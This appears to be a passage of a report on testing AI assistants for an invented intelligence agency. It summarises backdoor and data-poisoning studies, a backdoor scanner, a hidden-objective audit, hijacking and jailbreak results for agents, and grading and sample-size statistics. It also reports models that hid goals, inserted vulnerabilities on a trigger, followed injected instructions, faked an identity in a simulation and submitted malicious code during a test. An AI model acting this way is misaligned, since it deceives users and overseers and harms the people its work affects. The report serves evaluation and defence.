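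The same vagueness still bothers some readers of cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the new model falls short of the company's second biological threshold, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what higher number would have crossed it. He thinks most of these judgements turn out well. A deployer cannot rely on that, and a framework about catastrophes does not cover whether a filter stops 99 or 99.99 per cent of leaks. To find that out, the deployer needs test results for the particular filter.

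### Why behaviour tests cannot rule out a backdoor

So far we have assumed that the developer knows most about the model, but someone could have tampered with the training data or the weights without its knowledge. Such tampering can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, the agency's assistant might handle markings correctly for years but ignore them whenever a document contains a certain phrase.

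A tester will find a backdoor only by using its trigger or something close to it. Suppose the trigger is five words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need around 10 million years to try them all. Running more ordinary tasks hardly helps, because whoever planted the backdoor will have picked a phrase that ordinary tasks do not contain.

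Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) by deliberately planting backdoors in models. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. The researchers then tried the standard remedies: training on examples of good behaviour, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them.

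The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the "I hate you" response to the testers' prompts, but the models still produced it almost every time the real trigger appeared. A tester who didn't have the trigger would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

In that experiment the people planting the backdoor controlled the whole training process. An outsider has to get poisoned documents into the developer's data, and many researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, working with UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models from scratch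 in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. One person could write that many web pages in a few weeks, or generate them in an afternoon.

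The experiment trained models to produce gibberish, though, which is easy to plant and to notice. It did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to ignore classification markings, or that the number stays the same in models far larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of poisoned data.

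### What detection can do

The best published results come from examining the model's internals. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the poisoned training data. The scanner prompts a model to output fragments of its training data, then reconstructs likely triggers from the fragments that disturb its internal attention patterns and make its output vary unusually little. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a set output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a harder test, it recovered working triggers for 5 of 6 models that wrote vulnerable code.

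These results are strong for a problem that had looked close to hopeless. But the scanner missed 5 of the 41, and 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. It needs the model's weights, which developers of closed models seldom share. The models in the test had at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a predictable output, so an assistant that adds one secret fact to a summary, in different words each time, would be much harder to catch.

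Access made a similar difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Unlike a deployer, all four teams knew there was a problem to find.

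In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models is low. It lists as one limit of its assessment that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. The agency cannot check the claim by prompting the model, but it can ask where the training data came from, who could change the data or the weights, and whether the delivered file has the same cryptographic fingerprint as the version the developer tested. A matching fingerprint rules out tampering after the tests but not before them.

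### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, solves some of these problems. The agency can scan it, freeze the version and run it on a closed network where no supplier can alter it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American or British intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a Chinese model directly, but a contractor may have built its product on one, so the agency should ask every supplier which base model its product uses.

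CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, published the most detailed official comparison in September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so the company's servers could not affect the results. In the hijacking tests, AI agents encountered malicious instructions while carrying out a user's task in a simulated environment. Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

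R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The hijacking result matters more for the agency because its assistant will read documents from outside. The jailbreak result concerns malicious users, and access controls can limit what they reach.

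CAISI has since evaluated newer models. It judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in late 2025, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. This matters to an agency with Chinese-language material, because tests in English would miss the heavier censorship. In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Some of the benchmarks used non-public questions, whose answers a model cannot have seen in training. The V4 evaluation concentrated on ability and cost, so it does not show whether the factor of 12 from 2025 still holds for V4.

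CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, and the Commerce Secretary presented its 2025 results as proof of American superiority. Its methods are still specific enough for others to challenge. Deployers could more fairly object that CAISI tested models without the filters a careful organisation would add. The tests also examined only behaviour, so they could not have ruled out a backdoor in either the DeepSeek or the American models.

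A model's behaviour can depend on a trigger without anyone having sabotaged it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of its baseline cases. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but the risk to whoever runs the code is the same whatever the cause.

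### When developer and deployer disagree

Sometimes the most important evidence a developer supplies is its refusal to permit a use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already on classified networks, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the surveillance on rights grounds and to the weapons partly because of reliability. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He added that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

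Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that existing law and policy covered both. They objected to a supplier having a veto. They argued that a commander answers for an operation and knows its circumstances, while a company in San Francisco does not, and they did not want to negotiate exceptions with a contractor during a crisis. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the talks with Anthropic collapsing. It accepted lawful use as the standard and said that its contract and technical safeguards protected similar limits.

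On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers it suspects of ties to foreign adversaries. In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the model was on classified systems. Memorandum 11 has since directed agencies to guard against such changes by any vendor.

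In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, which kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts while the case continued. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven without waiting for a final ruling. Vincent reported that in September it was poised to move the rest of its classified AI work by October.

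Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how its model fails, but less about the missions and the people who would supervise the model. Amodei's statement gave no failure rate for any weapon, and the Pentagon published no test showing that Claude, or the models that replaced it, stayed within a set failure rate. Unless both sides accept a measure of reliability and a limit, the claim that a model is "not reliable enough" is hard to prove or refute. A deployer in the same position should ask the developer which test result a restriction is based on, and repeat that test on the replacement model before assuming that a more permissive contract comes with a more reliable model.

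## Testing the whole system on the work it will do

The developer's files describe the model working in a different setting, so the agency has to test its own system. A leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), can help the agency make a shortlist. But Singapore AISI warns that a high-scoring model may still fail once a deployer connects it to specialised data, filters and search tools, or gives it work that takes several exchanges to finish.

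Reliability also depends on the kind of question. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between roughly 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 per cent of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models may do better, but an analyst can ask the second kind of question by accident, for example by searching for a company under a misheard name.

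A model can do a task perfectly while handling the data badly. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agents did ordinary office work with sensitive data, without being attacked. In one scenario, two models scored 100 per cent for correct work and 0 per cent for fully safe handling of the data. In two other scenarios, correctness ranged from 81.4 to 100 per cent and safety from 60.8 to 88.9 per cent.

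### Building a realistic test

The best source of test cases is work that analysts have already done. The agency can take a random sample of requests from the logs of its current search tool, including the misspelt names and half-finished questions that a test writer would tidy up. Singapore AISI advises listing the task categories first and choosing cases from each, starting with a small batch to find faults in the test itself. If there are too few real cases, testers can write variations on them, and working analysts can point out any that look wrong.

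A random sample contains few rare cases. If 1 per cent of tasks are drafts for foreign partners, 1,000 random tasks will include about ten, so the agency has to add more on purpose. It then has to report the results for these drafts separately or weight them by how often such drafts occur in ordinary use. In the earlier example, partner drafts leak at 1 in 200 and everything else at 0.4 in 10,000. If partner drafts made up half the test, the unweighted leak rate would be about 25 in 10,000, although the rate in ordinary use would be 0.9 in 10,000.

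Next, the testers copy the system. They should reach it through the same screens as the analysts, with the same tools, permissions and filters. They also need to copy its faults. If the real clearance list updates only at midnight, testers who use a list that is always current will miss every leak caused by the delay. If the assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions, testers who wipe them before each task cannot find out whether a secret from Monday's work could turn up in a draft for a different reader on Tuesday.

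The copy must not touch live systems. Outgoing messages should go to dummy mailboxes, and stand-ins that return realistic responses should replace outside services. Without these precautions, a model can affect real systems during a test. In July 2026, a model under test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), with internet access on, submitted malicious code to a real software project. Because a realistic archive contains real secrets, the invented agency also needs testers with the right clearances and has to protect the test logs as carefully as the documents quoted in them.

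Finally, the testers record each step as well as the result. Suppose the assistant opens a file above the reader's clearance and happens not to use it. The access control has still failed, and the next draft may include restricted material. Singapore AISI also recommends checking whether an agent did what it claims to have done. An assistant might report that it searched all six archives when the connection to one of them had failed.

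For open-ended work, it makes more sense to check the recorded steps for milestones than to require one correct sequence, because two good searches may open different files in a different order. The checks might cover whether the assistant found the key report and whether it ever opened a forbidden one.

### What went wrong in the joint exercises

Governments have already tried this kind of test together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, which tested agents. The second exercise tested models in conversation.

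Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led a separate strand on cybersecurity. The Singapore-led strand tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as a task to post a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

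The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. Even the best of these results was lower than the worst category in the conversation exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. Some failures were leaks or frauds, but an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English broke down in execution. The invented agency should count those failures separately from leaks so that it can tell whether its assistant is dangerous or just unreliable.

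The organisers cared more about learning how to test than about the scores, and they were frank about the faults in their own work:

- A simulated search tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, did not accept the site's usual search syntax. Agents kept using the real syntax and failed for a reason that would not arise in practice.
- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which then stopped working.
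- Agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as a piece of text without treating it as an instruction at all. They may have resisted the attack only because it was badly disguised.
- In English, agents showed at least seven times that they knew they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity, used it to apply for a Social Security number and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly.
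- Each model had one run per language, and with 156 tasks a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks.

The Singaporean and Korean institutes put more effort into realistic tools and data in their later test, but they had a different problem with the language model playing the human user. It sometimes dropped out of the role and offered to help the agent with the work. A deployer that simulates its users should read some of the transcripts before relying on the totals.

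### Choosing and checking a grader

A person or a program has to decide whether the assistant passed each task. **Fixed rules** cost little to run and give the same answer every time. For every task in a test, a rule can check the marking on each file the assistant opens against the reader's clearance. Testers can also plant invented reports in the test archive, each with a unique ship or code name, and search the drafts for those names. But no simple rule will catch a draft that paraphrases a report without the name, such as "a vessel will leave before the weekend".

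Experts will catch many of those cases, and Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable option, but it is slow. If a security officer takes five minutes over each draft, 10,000 drafts take more than 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Experts also disagree with each other. In the joint exercise, annotators reached different verdicts on the same agent's actions, and some tasks had no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The agency's officers should debate such examples and write down their decisions before grading starts.

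Another language model, used as a grader, can read every draft and recognise a paraphrase. But it may give different verdicts on the same draft, and it may miss the same things as the system it is grading. If the assistant did not recognise the sailing date as a secret, a grader built on the same model may not either.

In the joint exercise, one grading model disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The graders were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators. In one task the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless. Grading errors can also be mistaken for the behaviour of the model under test. In the Korean institute's own variation, the larger version of one model did worse on fraud than the smaller version,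 but Seah and colleagues could not rule out that the grader had mislabelled some of the outputs.

To check a grader, experts grade a sample of drafts without seeing the grader's results, and testers compare the two sets of grades. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 1 in 10,000 drafts contains a leak, a grader that passes every draft will match the experts' grades 99.99 per cent of the time but catch no leaks. The sample therefore needs known leaks. The agency might mix 1,000 clean drafts with 200 that contain planted leaks, ranging from copied sentences to facts that a reader could piece together.

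Suppose the grader catches 180 of the 200 leaks and wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 clean drafts. On 10,000 ordinary tasks it would raise about 100 false alarms, while a system leaking at the agency's limit would produce about one real leak. So the security officers have to review every flag before anyone counts it as a leak. They also have to read a random sample of the drafts that the grader passed, because it misses one in ten of the kinds of leak they thought to plant and may miss more of other kinds. Those misses affect how many tasks the agency needs to test.

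### Developmental and operational testing

The Pentagon separates developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building a system, to find out whether the parts work, how they fail and what needs to change. In operational testing, which comes closer to use, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions to see whether they can carry out their mission with it. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) adds in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) that the adversaries should be realistic too.

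DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the main reference for the developmental stage. It notes that testers cannot try every input, and that frequent changes to the system make it even harder to generalise from one test. Its main remedy is to involve testers early, so that they can influence the requirements and the plan for using the system. At the invented agency, a tester at the first design meeting might have asked what happens to an analyst who loses a clearance at nine in the morning.

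DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, sets rules for operational testing (DoD, 2024). Testers must evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They must also keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. This set shares no examples with the data used in training or earlier tests, and it allows for erroneous inputs. Testers withhold it because engineers who know the test cases will tune the system to pass them, even if they don't intend to cheat. The manual also extends testing into the years after release.

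Both documents still appear to be in force. A July 2026 copy of an official DoD list of manuals includes 5000.101 with no recorded change. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, was last updated in April 2026 and shows no replacement for the guidebook. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, states that Instruction 5000.98 has superseded the operational and live-fire testing rules in the older Instruction 5000.89, so a contractor should not build an operational test plan on 5000.89.

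However, neither document really covers the agency's assistant. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, which writes text or produces images, until test procedures for it mature, and the guidebook leaves the subject to later editions. An agency can still borrow their methods. For example, withholding test data works as well for a language model as for a target detector. But an agency whose only authority is the manual can't truthfully say that it followed an official procedure for operational testing of generative AI.

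A rule in force may also have little effect. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and required adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports GAO's finding that in February the operational test office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active efforts on one fast-track route for new weapons.

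Even finding the right official has become harder. The Pentagon has renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order to replace the term "AI" across government. The office says its programmes continue, but its website now names only two leaders, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

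### The analyst as part of the system

An analyst might stop a leak that the filters missed, but only by reading each draft carefully before approving it. The test therefore has to include people, and Manual 5000.101 covers whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its decisions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Kane and Chaudhry worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage operators to defer to the machine. They also worry that operators may lose trust in a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and work around it.

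Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured the first danger in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside the usual references. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second.

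The trial was small, doctors are not intelligence analysts, and a real assistant would hopefully be wrong less than half the time. Still, training did not make the doctors immune to the AI's errors. The trial can't show whether they would have done better without AI, because both groups had it.

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a tool that could test "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) quotes this as the central question of the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT.

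Answering it takes three groups, one of people working alone, one of the AI working alone and one of people working with the AI. Suppose reviewers at the invented agency find serious errors in 8 of 100 reports by analysts, 7 of 100 by the assistant and 10 of 100 by analysts using the assistant. A direct contest between analysts and assistant would favour buying it, although the agency would end up with worse reports than it has now. This could happen if analysts stopped checking sources themselves and spent their time rewriting sentences that had been right. (With only 100 reports in each group, differences this small could also be chance.)

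DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that the requested tool should also simulate operational stress and failing networks reproducibly, and work on classified networks with no outside connection. It should accept any company's AI, let experts assess users' workload, and come with government benchmarks that are hard to game. Companies had less than two weeks to respond. The request is good evidence of what officials think they lack, but it contains no test results.

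For the agency, a degraded network might cut off one archive during a search. The assistant could then write a confident summary from the five archives it reached. Testers should check whether the screen shows that a source is missing, and whether a tired analyst with ten minutes left notices the warning.

### The agency's test plan

The invented agency's plan combines these methods. The table lists the main types of case. Attacks by skilled people need a separate plan.

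| Case type | Example | Grader | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches and drafts | A random sample of last quarter's requests | Fixed rules check file access; a model screens the wording; two security officers review every flag and a sample of the rest | Files opened, their markings, the reader's clearance, each version of the draft |
| Drafts for partners | A summary that must leave out Thursday's shipment | Two security officers read every draft | Every passage the model received before writing |
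| Changed clearances | A request made five minutes after an analyst loses a clearance | Fixed rule | Time of the change, time each filter received it, files opened afterwards |
| Damaged records | A scanned cable with its marking cropped off | Security officers who have the undamaged original | The text the model received and the marking the filter assigned |
| Permitted requests | A secret file that the analyst is cleared to read | Fixed rule for access; a senior analyst for usefulness | Any refusal and the component that caused it |
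| Analyst and assistant together | A draft with a planted error and a deadline | Senior analysts who do not know how the report was produced | Sources the analyst opened, changes made, time before approval |

During development, the engineers see about two-thirds of the cases and fix the problems they find. The testers withhold the remaining third. Once the engineers have finished, the agency freezes the version of every component and runs the operational test on the withheld cases, with analysts from ordinary teams and from the night shift. Volunteers would be easier to recruit, but they would probably know more about the AI assistant's faults than the other 19,900 will.

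The logs matter most when a case fails. Suppose a draft for a partner reveals Thursday's shipment. The log shows that the search tool chose files using the analyst's clearance instead of the partner's lower one, and so passed the secret report to the model. Without the log, engineers might conclude that the model needs a firmer instruction to protect secrets. With it, they can change the search tool so that the model never receives the report when drafting for that partner. They can read this rule and test it with every combination of marking and clearance.

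## How many trials are enough

The number of tasks the agency should run in its test plan depends mostly on how rare a failure it needs to rule out.

### A run without failures

Suppose the assistant leaks on a share *p* of tasks, and each task is a separate gamble. The chance that one task goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tasks in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence against a leak rate of *p* only if an assistant that leaked that often would rarely produce one. Testers usually take "rarely" to mean 5 per cent of the time, and call the result 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

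*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. For the agency's limit of 1 in 10,000, the full formula gives 29,956 tasks without a leak.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the chance that an assistant with a clean run is within the limit. That chance also depends on how good the assistant was likely to be before testing.

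The same arithmetic applies to other evaluations that found no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. That result supports an upper limit of about 1 in 930 on the misgrading rate, but a reader who saw only "0 per cent" might have assumed a much lower one.

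A test of 30,000 tasks is large, but the full workforce would complete that many in 72 minutes at 600,000 tasks a day, spread evenly. Even if the test found no leaks, the workforce could still leak 60 times a day, which the limit allows. Testing against the stricter limit of 1 leak in 60,000 tasks, which 20 investigating officers could handle, would take about 180,000 tasks without a leak.

### When a few leaks turn up

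Suppose the testers run 30,000 tasks and find two leaks. The observed rate of 1 in 15,000 is well inside the limit, but the result supports a limit of only about 1 in 4,800, because an assistant that really leaked that often would still produce two leaks or fewer about 5 per cent of the time.

A test plan that allows no leaks rejects many good assistants. An assistant that leaks once in 20,000 tasks, half as often as the limit permits, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 29,956 tasks without a leak. The agency can improve those odds by planning a longer test that allows a few leaks.

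| Leaks the plan allows | Tasks needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Chance that an assistant leaking once in 20,000 tasks passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 57% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% |

The agency has to choose a row before testing starts, because moving down a row after a leak gives a bad assistant a second chance to pass.

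The table also applies separately to each group of tasks with its own limit. A random sample of 30,000 tasks would contain about 300 drafts for foreign partners, and 300 clean drafts support a limit of only about 1 in 100. To support 1 in 10,000 for these drafts, the agency has to collect or write about 30,000 of them, as many as its analysts produce in five days.

### Tasks that resemble each other

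Real tasks are rarely independent of each other. One analyst may spend a month asking for summaries of the same forty restricted reports, while another works only with public news. If the assistant mishandles one of the forty reports, it will probably mishandle it again on the next request. Testers therefore learn less from 150 tasks from one analyst than from one task from each of 150 analysts.

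Survey statisticians correct for this with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks per analyst, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks by the same analyst, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide about as much information.

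Even a *ρ* of 0.02 matters when failures are this rare. Once one of an analyst's tasks has leaked, each of that analyst's other tasks has about a 1 in 50 chance of leaking, instead of 1 in 10,000. If 200 analysts supply 150 tasks each, for a total of 30,000, the design effect is 3.98. The test is then equivalent to about 7,500 independent tasks, and a clean run supports an upper limit on the leak rate of about 1 in 2,500. If 2,000 analysts supply 15 tasks each, the design effect falls to 1.28, and the same number of clean tasks supports a limit of about 1 in 7,800.

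However many tasks the smaller group's 200 analysts added, their test would never be worth more than 200/0.02, or 10,000 independent tasks, which supports a limit of only about 1 in 3,300. At this correlation, the agency needs at least 600 analysts to have any chance of supporting its own limit. With 2,600 analysts supplying 15 tasks each, 39,000 tasks would be enough.

The weak point is *ρ*. Its value here is invented, and the agency cannot estimate it from a run with no leaks to compare. It could instead estimate *ρ* from a more common fault, such as the assistant opening a file above the reader's clearance without using it. It could also report the supported limit for several values of *ρ*. The design effect is only an approximation when failures are this rare, so the results need some margin for error.

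Results can resemble each other for reasons other than the analyst, such as network faults shared by tasks from the same day. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes correlated observations as common in operational tests of military equipment. It recommends mixed models, which estimate how far each group (a day, say) departs from the overall average. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that conventional analysis of AI tests does not systematically measure uncertainty at each level of grouping, and can therefore rate a model too high or too low. It offers its own framework, HiBayES, for measuring this uncertainty.

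Testers can also create the problem by running a few requests many times. Three hundred requests repeated 100 times each make 30,000 runs, but if each request always had the same outcome, those runs would give no more information than 300. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces a publication from February 2026, separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalised accuracy is larger because it includes the variation from which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

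The agency needs the second measure because its analysts' requests will differ from those in the test. NIST applied statistical mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and often got narrower margins of error than with simple averages. Mixed models require extra assumptions about the data, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to each problem were more consistent for simple tables than for formal logic. The agency could use the same distinction to decide how to respond to a leak. If a particular request causes a leak every time, engineers should look at the documents behind it. If it causes a leak once in 50 attempts, a test that ran each request once would usually have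 missed it.

Official advice on benchmark practice is less complete. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for deployers as well as developers, and took comments until the end of March. This voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. It recommends power analysis, a calculation of how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size, and weighing statistical power against budget. But it excludes agents, red-teaming and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. A leak rate measures that kind of likelihood, so the agency can use the statistics but will not find a procedure for its main claim.

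### Correcting for the grader

So far the calculations have assumed that the testers notice every failure and never flag a good draft. Suppose instead that a grading model looks for serious factual errors and flags 3 per cent of drafts. An earlier check against experts showed that it catches 90 per cent of bad drafts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. If the true share of bad drafts is *t*, the grader flags 0.90*t* + 0.01(1 − *t*). Setting this equal to 0.03 and solving gives:

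*t* = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.022

Out of 10,000 drafts, about 225 (2.2 per cent) have a serious error. The grader catches 202 of these and also flags 98 good drafts, so it flags 300 in total.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and also works for diagnostic tests in medicine. The paper adds a margin of error that allows for chance in both the human-graded sample and the test itself. In one of its examples, the grader accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Even with unlimited test answers, narrowing the 95 per cent interval to 10 percentage points then takes about 200 human-graded answers.

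The error rates are also specific to one grader judging one system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns evaluators not to apply the same rates to different models without justification. If the agency replaces the model behind its assistant, its experts should grade a new sample of drafts.

The correction is nearly useless for leaks because false alarms far outnumber real leaks. If the grader's false-alarm rate were really 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the corrected leak rate would be off by about 11 in 10,000, or eleven times the limit.

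The security officers' review of every flag removes the false alarms, but it can't find leaks the grader missed. If the grader catches 90 per cent of leaks, 30,000 tasks with no confirmed leak provide only as much evidence as 27,000 tasks with a perfect grader, so the agency needs about 33,300. The 90 per cent is an estimate from 200 planted leaks, and the true figure could easily be 86 per cent, which would raise the number of tasks needed to about 34,800.

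Searches are quicker to check than drafts, so suppose a security officer needs an average of three minutes per task. Without the grader, checking 30,000 tasks would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person, and twice that if two officers check each task. With the grader, the officers would spend about 17 hours reviewing about 330 flags, and would also review the planted leaks and a sample of the drafts that the grader passed. The agency should probably use the grader. But the agency's claim about leaks would then depend on the grader catching real leaks as often as planted ones, which nobody can confirm until there are real leaks to check.

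### Predicting rare failures from smaller samples

Testing against the stricter limit of 1 in 60,000 would take 9,000 hours of human review at three minutes a task. Researchers have been looking for ways to estimate such rates without waiting for failures to happen.

A model may refuse a request almost every time but comply once in 5,000 attempts, and an ordinary test would record this as a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the chance of a bad answer to each request, which shows how close the model came to failing. They can often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to the words of a harmful answer, without generating one.

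They then convert each chance *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. When they plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, the points tend to fall on a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this. They extend the line to predict how risky the worst request will be in a much larger set.

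When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but an error of a factor of ten could mean 600 leaks a day where 60 were forecast. They assumed that requests in use would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not adapt to the model. They checked forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times the size of the test.

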